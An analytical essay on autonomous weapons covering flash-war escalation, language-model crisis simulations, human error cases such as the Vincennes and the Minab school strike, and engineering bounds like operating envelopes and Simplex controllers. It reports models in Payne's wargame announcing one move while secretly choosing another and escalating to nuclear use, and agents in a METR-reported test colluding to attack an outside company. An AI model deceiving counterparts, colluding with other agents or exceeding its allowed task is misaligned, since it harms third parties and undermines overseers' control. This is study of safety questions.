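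An incident that happened between those two accidents is closer to a flash war. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot took this as an attack, fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died. Both sides belonged to the same armed forces, shared a command and wanted to avoid a fight, but they still exchanged threats until one fired. Opponents would have less reason to assume that a threat was a mistake. Unlike in a flash war, the pilot was human, and the exchange ended after one shot because the radar no longer worked.

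Perrow's theory explains why designers cannot expect to prevent every accident, but it does not predict how often accidents will happen. It also becomes hard to disprove if accidents are taken as evidence for it and years without them are attributed to luck. Military systems also vary greatly in how tightly they are coupled to one another. Trading programs can act thousands of times a second, but a patrol boat takes minutes to close on another vessel, which gives people on shore time to intervene if they still have a radio link. The argument that a flash war could occur is therefore stronger for missile defences, electronic warfare and attacks on computer networks than for slow vehicles that are far apart.

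### Wargames and simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to study these interactions because they cannot run a real crisis as an experiment. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, a US research organisation, in which people played governments in a future East Asian crisis and the armed forces on both sides relied heavily on AI and autonomous systems. It reports that the speed of the systems led to escalation the players had not intended, and concludes that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. The exercise was exploratory and the participants had to imagine how future machines would behave, so it is better evidence of what specialists expect than of how the machines would act.

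Later studies let language models make the decisions. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each govern a fictional country for 14 simulated days. They tested five models this way, and all five escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2023 and gave every country the same one.

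Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set different models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. In every turn:

1. Both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move.
2. Each announced publicly what it would do and privately chose what it would actually do. The two could differ.
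3. The moves took effect simultaneously, so neither model could wait to see the other's.
4. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one. Only that model learned that this was an accident.

The models chose from 30 options, described in words, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale that the models did not see: 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war.

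The result that bears most directly on interaction comes from a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, which three different pairs played:

| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude against Gemini | 850 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 against Claude | 575 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | 125 | 40 |

In the same situation, the crisis developed differently depending on which models were playing. Someone who had watched only GPT-5.2's game against itself might have approved the model as cautious. Each pair played only one game, so chance could explain some of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect from the booksellers' condition.

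At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Threats seldom worked. Payne could observe the opponent's response to 268 nuclear moves, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game.

Deadlines sharply changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without one, it lost all four of its matches against the other models, and its highest level in a game was typically 175. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its highest level was typically 900. Its past behaviour then misled its opponents. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

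Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games and caused two of the three full nuclear wars. Gemini chose the third deliberately. In one of the accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had ordered a nuclear campaign it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation turned this into all-out war. Payne's account of the accidental wars is not entirely consistent. In some footnotes GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but in the main text it chose lower escalation levels, 725 in one game and 950 in the other.

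There are good reasons not to read these figures as forecasts. The study covered only twenty-one games, and Payne acknowledges that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed to the change in behaviour. The game also pushed its players towards aggression, because it measured success largely by territory, ended every match with a winner, and told some leaders that they were unpredictable or that their opportunity might not come again. Unlike the comparison of experts with language models described earlier, the study had no human players, so nobody knows how often people under the same instructions would have conceded. Payne also stresses that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

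Even so, the study weakens the common assurance that a model has been shown to be restrained. A developer's tests show this only for the opponents and time limits tested, and the model may behave quite differently with others.

Machines can also surprise their designers by cooperating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a security test in July had communicated with one another and jointly attacked an outside company. Nobody had planned this coordination. The group did something that tests of single agents would not have revealed, although the incident was not a small flash war, because the agents were neither weapons nor opponents.

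### Why there has been no flash war so far

Nobody has recorded a flash war. This is evidence that such events are not common, but its strength depends on how many encounters could have led to one. If 1,000 independent encounters have passed without runaway escalation, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. A rate of 0.3 per cent would still produce about 30 cases in the next 10,000 encounters. The calculation also assumes that future encounters will resemble past ones, and few systems with broad discretion are publicly known to have faced each other so far.

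Automated defences, however, have operated near one another for decades. Eckersley concedes this, but argues that adding AI will make failures more likely and harder to understand. What the older weapons respond to may better explain their good record. A ship's automatic gun fires at incoming missiles, not because another ship's gun has become more alert, and its shells do not look like an attack to a gun on the other side. One system's response therefore does not trigger the next, which makes the product of the two factors close to zero. This is a reason to be fairly relaxed about a new system that does the same narrow job faster, but it offers little reassurance about patrol boats that respond to each other's movements.

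Human crises also escalate. Richardson devised his equations to describe governments, and before the First World War statesmen repeatedly underestimated how firmly their opponents would respond. Machines might do better in some respects, because engineers can read a fixed rule and calculate its factor, which they cannot do for a commander's judgment under stress. But machines leave less time to stop the escalation. Two boats whose responses multiply by 1.17 every ten seconds reach a hundred times the starting level in five minutes. Two governments that take a day over each round need a month, during which ambassadors can meet and ministers can change their minds.

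Designers can slow the machines down by making a boat wait before each response, or get a person's approval before it goes beyond warning shots. A fixed ceiling on what the boat may do by itself works even if nobody knows the other boat's factor, because the response stops growing once it reaches the ceiling. However, a boat that pauses alone may be sunk while it waits, whereas the five-second pause in 2010 was fair to everyone because it stopped all trading in the contract at once. Pauses also do not remove the cause of the problem. US exchanges introduced further automatic halts after 2010, and Scharre notes that on one day in August 2015 trading programs set off more than 1,000 of them.

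Opponents can reduce that drawback by agreement. Under a 1972 treaty on incidents at sea, American and Soviet ships exchanged agreed signals and refrained from aiming weapons at each other in mock attacks. Eckersley similarly wants armed forces to discuss their automated systems and agree on design limits and checks that prevent feedback between them. He admits that distrust is an obstacle. But both sides would benefit from avoiding an accidental war, and they could agree on a signal without revealing their software.

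For the two patrol boats, the signal could be a pattern of lights that means "holding fire", which would work even when the radio is jammed. Both boats' cameras would have to detect it in fog and at night, and both programs would have to lower the level of their response when it was detected. Each navy would also have to decide how close a boat showing those lights could come, since an enemy could display them before an attack.

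## Whether humans do better when the situation is new

The case for bounding autonomous systems rests partly on its fifth premise, that people would do better than machines in a situation nobody foresaw. A fair test would put officers and machines through the same surprises and count the errors each made. The debate relies mostly on a few famous incidents, the official inquiries into some of them, and psychological research on how people decide under pressure.

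### Petrov and Arkhipov

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. His instructions required him to report a launch warning to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

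Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. None of this was in the procedure. He called his decision a gut feeling and later put the odds of being right at about even.

Petrov's main argument can be written as arithmetic, using invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, one attack in 100 would open with only five missiles, and the satellites produce a false alarm of this kind on one night in 1,000. A false alarm is then 0.001 / (0.00001 × 0.01), or 10,000 times, more likely than an attack. A program could do this calculation if somebody had supplied the numbers. Petrov's advantage was that he realized for himself, while the sirens were sounding, that the second number mattered.

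Vasili Arkhipov was a senior officer on the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, recounts that American warships were dropping practice depth charges to force the submarine to surface. Its officers had not heard from Soviet command for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45 °C, and they believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and, on Leys's account, had permission to use them without asking Moscow. A launch required Arkhipov's consent, and he refused because he judged that the Americans were not attacking. The launch procedure did not specify how to distinguish a signal from an attack.

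Much of this story comes from veterans' recollections published decades later, which conflict on what the captain ordered and whether the submarines had standing permission to fire.

### The cases people remember

Both men became famous because no war followed. If an officer had wrongly confirmed an attack and started a nuclear war, few people would have survived to study his decision. We also don't know the names of most officers who reported a false alarm that a superior then dismissed. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that one officer's report could not have triggered a nuclear response, because Moscow required several systems to agree. Russia had an interest in saying this, but if it is true, Petrov was one of several safeguards.

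The same kind of judgement has also led to mistakes. On 7 December 1941, two privates at a new radar station in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who knew that American bombers were due from California, told them not to worry. The aircraft were the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, Tyler discounted a warning from unfamiliar equipment because of what he knew about the wider situation. Petrov's success is therefore weak evidence that such reasoning is reliable.

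### An airliner over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry, which compared the crew's testimony with recorded data from the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members had reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had announced a military code, which his equipment may have picked up from another aircraft at the airport. The "F-14" label spread through the control room, and others then called out falling altitudes while the recorded altitude was rising. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and the captain fired.

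The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, but his view did not reach the Vincennes in time.

This is strong evidence against the fifth premise. The crew got the altitude wrong even though the machine had it right, in the kind of confusing encounter where human judgement is supposed to help. A simple rule against firing on an aircraft that was climbing in a commercial corridor would have saved the passengers. But an autonomous Vincennes might still have fired, since a program that gave enough weight to the mistaken military code could have made the same error.

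### The Patriot crews of 2003

The two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in the Iraq war combined errors by people and software. A British board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado. Besides the probable failure of the aircraft's identification equipment, it found several contributing causes:

- The software's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were too broad for the conditions in Iraq.
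- The battery did not yet have all its communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

The board added that if the crew had waited instead of acting on the mistaken classification, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

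The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of Patriot in 2005. It described a largely automatic operating procedure and operators whom the army had trained to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more involvement and control. Both inquiries make it hard to attribute the shootdowns to human or machine failure alone. The crews were formally in charge, but they had little independent information with which to dispute what the screen showed.

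### The soldier in the critics' argument

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and reliably turns thought into action. Heller contrasts this soldier with decades of psychological research on cognitive and social biases, physical limits, situational pressures and negative emotions. He also considers attempts to train people out of their biases.

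A 2005 study by Harris Lieberman and colleagues found that attention, memory and reasoning deteriorated severely in members of an elite US Army unit after about two days of simulated combat in hot weather with little sleep. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half of soldiers agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as others to report mistreating civilians. Heller therefore argues that critics overrate compassion, because stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and compassion can itself lead to bad outcomes.

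He is right that any comparison should use real soldiers, such as the captain who fires warning shots at people who wave. But he concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. That is a forecast about sensors and software, and evidence of human weakness cannot establish it. That evidence also does not separate ordinary situations from new ones. A machine that never tires could be much better than soldiers at routine identifications and still be worse in a new situation such as the tow.

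Heller also argues that an autonomous weapon decides nothing, because it only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, and that those people have decided to kill. This may be a good account of who is responsible. For the tow, however, it means that the human decision came months earlier, from designers who were thinking about launches in general, and that nobody has judged this particular launch, with its dead engine and waving crew.

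### What experts do in unfamiliar conditions

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders had seldom compared options. Klein called what they did instead recognition-primed decision-making:

1. The commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar type. The type brings with it a goal, cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and a usual response.
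2. She imagines carrying out that response here.
3. If she foresees no serious problem, she acts. If she does, she adapts the response or considers another.
4. If events contradict her expectations, she reconsiders what type of situation it is.

The fourth step matters most for unforeseen situations. In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like a kitchen fire at the back of a house. The fire did not respond as it should have, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. The lieutenant did not know why, but he noticed the mismatch and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed.

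Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, joined Klein in 2009 to work out when expert intuition deserves trust. They agreed that the environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and that the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

By this standard, nobody has a trustworthy intuition about whether a nuclear attack has begun, since nobody has practised on real ones. Petrov's explicit reasoning about the five missiles therefore deserves more credit than his gut feeling. The lieutenant, by contrast, had attended many kitchen fires and knew how they behave. Experience can help people notice that a situation is strange without telling them what to do about it. Under stress, people can fail even to notice, as when the Vincennes crew had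 decided they were under attack and misread the altitude to fit that belief.

### Leaving it to the machine

People who work with software may also stop checking things for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine did not report it (an error of omission), or follow the machine's wrong advice although other information contradicts it (an error of commission).

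Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in 1999, using student volunteers in a simplified flight task. Some volunteers had an automated aid that was usually right. On events the aid failed to report, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for volunteers without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate instruments were in front of them. Experience offers only limited protection. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation's failures.

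In a 2024 experiment closer to military work, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introductory course might make some users more likely to rely on AI too much. None of these experiments reproduced a wartime command centre, so we cannot use their percentages to estimate how often a targeting officer would miss an error. They do show that how well a person catches mistakes alone is a poor predictor of how well she will catch them when working with a machine.

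### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

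The strike on the school is relevant because people were in charge at every stage, with help from software, and circumstances had changed since the target was first described. The site had been part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show a fence between the school and the base by 2016, and painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. The school was therefore unforeseen only in the sense that the official target record did not show it. The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

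Unnamed officials have given two accounts of what went wrong next. In the account Bloomberg reported, staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on Maven. This Palantir system combines more than 150 kinds of data for planning and targeting. Some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, for reasons that are unclear. They also used Maven to do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

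CNN's sources describe nearly the opposite mistake. In *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, Aydogan (2026) relays their account that the Pentagon's target-development platform did show alerts that old records needed checking, but commanders in a hurry set the alerts aside. Staff had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified.

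In the first account, people were reassured because the software gave no warning, which resembles the omission errors in the flight experiments. In the second, the software gave a warning and people overruled it. Both accounts could be true, since they may concern different programs. But they would call for different remedies, because a better alarm would not have helped commanders who were already ignoring one.

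Both sets of officials also point to cuts in the teams that assess danger to civilians. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

The most detailed official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found no evidence of military use of the school and judged the attack reckless. The mission said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there and did not adequately check it. The accounts of stale records do not include that detail, and nobody has publicly reconciled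 them with the mission's account.

The Pentagon has published no findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October officials planned to withhold their report until after the elections and told reporters that the investigation was continuing. It is therefore not established who approved the target, whether that person saw a warning about this record, or whether any AI component, as opposed to an ordinary database, made a difference. The reporting does give good reason to doubt that human approval ensures human judgement. Witnesses made the same point to Congress in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

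Software might have prevented the strike. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies. NDTV reports that targeting experts also suggest automatic checks against public maps. Such checks would be useful and take few resources, but somebody would have to act on what they find.

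### Refusing, asking and answering for it

Defenders of human judgement have two good replies to Heller that don't depend on an idealised soldier. The first is that people's errors vary, whereas copies of a program tend to fail alike. Suppose the patrol boat's software wrongly labels a vessel as hostile in 1 encounter in 100, and an officer on shore, judging the same pictures by herself, would do so in 1 in 10. Although she is wrong ten times as often, she can still make the boat safer. If it may fire only when both agree, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly label a vessel as hostile in only 1 encounter in 1,000. However, she will also stop some justified attacks.

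Most of that benefit disappears if she defers to the software. If she accepts its label nine times in ten and judges for herself the other time, the pair wrongly agree in 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) of encounters, or about 9 in 1,000, compared with 10 in 1,000 for the software alone. The Patriot crews were in roughly this position. People can also mislead one another, as happened with the "F-14" label on the Vincennes, so adding officers does not guarantee independent opinions.

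The other reply is that people can refuse an order, ask what it means and explain afterwards what they did. Arkhipov's refusal mattered because the procedure made it binding. But refusal is less common than the famous cases suggest, and engineers can build a machine that declines to fire or requests instructions. Human explanations are also unreliable. The Vincennes crew sincerely reported a descending aircraft, but investigators found from the ship's data that it was climbing. A machine, however, cannot bear the consequences of its actions. A court can punish an officer, and a legislature can question her and her superiors, although dividing responsibility for an autonomous system's actions raises its own problems.

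The evidence does not support the fifth premise in its general form. Petrov and Arkhipov handled new situations well, but the crew of the Vincennes failed with correct data in front of them, and nobody has measured which outcome is more typical. A weaker claim still holds, that people fail differently from machines and remain answerable for what they do. But they are held to account only if someone insists on it. Nine months after the Minab strike, its causes had still not been named, and members of Congress were trying to compel the Pentagon to release its findings, according to the Russian regional outlet 72news.ru (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

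The weaker claim is still a reason to keep a person involved, but it also limits how that can be done. An officer on shore who receives the words "enemy launch" and has ten seconds to approve will contribute very little. She could help a good deal if she saw the pictures the boat took before she saw the label it assigned, had time to radio the fishing vessel, and knew that the boat would hold fire until she answered.

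## Bounding the system instead of reproducing the human

An officer on shore can spend a minute studying a picture only if the boat reliably holds fire until she answers. Engineers can build in that reliability without making the boat judge as she does. They need to list the few things the boat may do by itself, give it a way to detect when a situation falls outside that list, and decide what it does then. This approach is ordinary in civilian engineering. The ICRC (2019) pointed out to the government experts in Geneva that safety standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for human supervision, shutdown, predictability and operating limits.

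### What a predictable weapon is

People who ask for a predictable weapon may be asking for different things. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, separates three senses of the word:

- Technical predictability means that the system performs as well in use as it did in testing.
- Operational predictability means that users can anticipate what it will do on a given mission.
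- Predictable effects are consequences that users can anticipate.

A robot vacuum cleaner that always cleans the whole room is technically reliable, even though its owner cannot say which corner it will be in at noon. Similarly, the patrol boat could correctly identify 999 out of 1,000 launches, both in its trials and in the strait, and its commander would still not know which vessel it will fire on tonight, or where. Its effects are even harder to anticipate. For example, a trawler that it correctly warns off may steer into a minefield.

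Better software improves mainly the technical kind. The other two depend on what the boat encounters, so the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* recommends limits on the task, the surroundings, the time and the area. Suppose an unforeseen event occurs on average once in every 5,000 square-kilometre-hours of patrol. A boat that covers 200 square kilometres for 24 hours will encounter about 0.96 such events on average, which gives a 62 per cent chance of at least one. A boat that covers 20 square kilometres for six hours has about a 2.4 per cent chance.

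However, forty small patrols that together cover the same water for the same time would meet just as many surprises. Shorter patrols help because a person reassesses the situation before each new one starts.

The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the crew already knows or suspects. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours until it finds a radar. Scharre points out that the same fault in the targeting software would be more dangerous in the Harpy, because it has over 30 times as long to come across the wrong target.

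### The operating envelope in practice

Armed forces already set bounds on their autonomous weapons. According to Boulanin and colleagues, people decide where, when and for how long each existing system operates and what types of target it may attack. Sentry guns that automatically detect intruders pass the decision to fire to a control centre. Some weapons shut down, cancel the mission or destroy themselves if they encounter a situation outside their programming.

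For the patrol boat, an envelope might work like this:

1. Before departure, the commander sets the zone, the hours, the permitted targets, the minimum visibility and the number of attacks the boat may make without contacting shore.
2. Before every shot, the software compares the latest readings with each limit.
3. If any reading is outside its limit or missing, the gun stays locked.
4. The boat then carries out a fallback that the commander chose in advance.

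Without the word "missing" in step 3, a broken camera would count as clear weather. The check also depends on accurate readings. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, the boat may compute a position inside its zone while it is in neutral waters. A second fix from the radar outline of the coast would expose the error.

Some useful limits, such as "only where there are no civilians", cannot be measured from the boat, so armed forces try to arrange the surroundings instead, for example by warning ships and aircraft to keep out. This method has a mixed record. Boulanin and colleagues note that armies fenced and marked minefields for the same reason, but these measures failed to protect civilians, which led states to prohibit anti-personnel mines in 1997.

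### Detecting the unfamiliar

Limits on place and time do not help when something strange happens within them, so engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The detector estimates how common each combination of readings was in past encounters, and engineers set a threshold that, say, 99 per cent of those encounters pass. The gun locks whenever an encounter falls below it.

False alarms are the immediate difficulty. Suppose the boat has 1,000 encounters a month, one of them is truly new, and the detector catches nine in ten new events but also wrongly flags about 1 percent of familiar ones. It will raise about ten false alarms for every real one. Operators may start to ignore such a system, a habit that Boulanin and colleagues call under-trust.

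Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh also pointed out in 2021 that whether an event counts as rare can depend on how engineers choose to measure it. Let *x* be a launch's speed as a fraction of its top speed, and suppose recorded launches follow the density 2*x*, so that most were moving fast. A drifting launch, with *x* near 0, has a density near 0, and the detector flags it. Now suppose the engineers instead record energy of motion, *y* = *x*², which carries the same information. The probability that *y* is below any value *c* is the probability that *x* is below √*c*, which is *c*. The density of *y* is therefore 1 everywhere, and the detector can't use it to distinguish the drifting launch from the others.

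Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no learning method is guaranteed to come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input. They also found more restricted conditions in which learning works. The intuition is that a detector has to accept some readings, so a new situation that produces only those readings will pass. If the boat's detector examines one vessel at a time, the tow is such a situation.

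Detectors are still worth having because they cost little and can catch an iced-over lens or a type of ship that the boat has never recorded. But the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that a situation is ordinary.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Engineers cannot fully verify a large neural network, but they may not need to if something simpler can stop it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described the arrangement in 2001 under the name Simplex:

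1. A complex controller, which may contain mistakes, normally steers.
2. Engineers write a second controller that is simple enough to verify, and work out every state from which it can still bring the system to safety.
3. A monitor checks many times a second whether the next action would leave that set of states.
4. If it would, the simple controller takes over.

The US Air Force uses a similar idea to protect pilots. Since 2014 its F-16s have carried software that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point where it can still avoid the ground, the software rolls it upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits the software with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

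For the patrol boat, the calculation might be about avoiding collisions. If the boat is travelling at 15 metres a second and slows by 0.5 metres a second every second, it needs 30 seconds and 225 metres to stop. A one-second delay adds 15 metres, so the simple controller must take over at least 240 metres from a stationary obstacle. A ship approaching at the same speed would cover 465 metres in those 31 seconds, so the controller would have to take over at least 705 metres away. The guarantee holds only if no ship approaches faster than the engineers assumed.

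This method suits limits that engineers can write as an inequality, such as distance, depth, speed or the border of a zone. Nobody can write "these people are surrendering" that way. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) adds that backup measures can make a system more complex or weaken human oversight. An override should therefore stay small, even if that leaves some dangers uncovered.

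### Dogfights with a safety pilot

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme has tested a complex controller with protections of this kind in a real aircraft. Learned software flew a modified F-16 called the X-62A, and it had to follow training rules that forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision. In a simulated contest in 2020, the winning program had beaten an experienced pilot 5–0, partly by using such attacks.

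The software first flew the X-62A in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that engineers wrote safety algorithms into it and sometimes revised the flight software within a day. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off independently, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

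DARPA also says that the AI broke none of the training rules that protect airmen, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. This is impressive, since dogfighting is fast and the aircraft were real. But AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that officials did not disclose who won, so outsiders cannot tell how much fighting ability the software lost by staying within the rules. The rules were also convenient, because they set a minimum distance and a minimum height, and both sides in the exercise wanted everyone to land safely.

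### How much a clean record proves

AVweb reports 21 test flights. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a system that fails each trial with probability *p* passes all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

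| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 800 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take some 4,700 trials. For 21 clean flights the bound is about 13 per cent per flight. That figure is optimistic, because the engineers kept changing the software and the flights were not repeated trials of one program. Each flight contained many chances to break a rule, which counts in the software's favour, but manoeuvres within a flight are not independent trials.

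Scharre notes that even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean hundreds of attacks on friendly forces in a campaign with as many encounters as the Patriots had over Iraq.

The bound covers only situations like those in the trials. Suppose the patrol boat passes 3,000 trials, but 1 per cent of its wartime encounters are of a kind that no trial included, and it might fail in all of those encounters. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the 0.1 per cent bound from the trials alone. A million more trials of the old kinds would reduce it only to about 1 per cent.

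A software update restarts the count of trials, unless engineers can show that the change does not affect the behaviour they tested. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* argues that no armed force could afford to keep retesting systems that it continually upgrades, and that retesting a system that learns constantly is impossible. Freezing the software during a deployment avoids the problem of constant learning. Simulators make large numbers of trials affordable, but they can only test situations that somebody has programmed.

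### Measuring how hard a situation is

DARPA's ASIMOV programme tries to make the choice of test situations more systematic. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme aims to measure the "ethical difficulty" of a proposed use and how ready an autonomous system is for it. Researchers generate variations of a military scenario, from easy to hard, and look for ways to score them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* reports that an "ethical autonomy language" would let testers describe the difficulty of specific scenarios in common terms. It also reports an $8 million contract for the company COVAR. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the scheme to the readiness levels engineers have used for new technology since the 1970s.

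DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach. The programme is due to last 24 months, and DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

A commander could bound the boat's autonomy by letting it act alone in situations below some level of difficulty and requiring a person above it. Generating variations of a scenario is also an efficient way to find failures. If a scenario has ten features with three settings each, there are 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen scenarios include every pair of settings from different features at least once. Testers would then meet every case in which two particular settings together cause trouble.

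But somebody has to choose the ten features. If they are things like weather, number of civilians and type of vessel, no combination of them will include a tow rope. A difficulty score could make matters worse here by rating a calm morning with two vessels as easy.

### Handing the decision back to a person

When the boat reaches a limit, the natural fallback is to ask someone. Scharre describes a 1999 case in which this sort of control worked. A weapons officer in an F-15E was using a missile's camera to steer it towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no recognisable radar.

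The officer had been watching the target all along, but people often do worse when they must suddenly take over from a machine. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected while the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots realised within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, but then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, killing all 228 people on board. Boulanin and colleagues quote an American commander of Patriot batteries who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

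ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to time-critical defence. A legal minimum would at least stop people from approving attacks faster than anyone can read. But five seconds is enough only for someone who already understands the scene, as the officer in the F-15E did.

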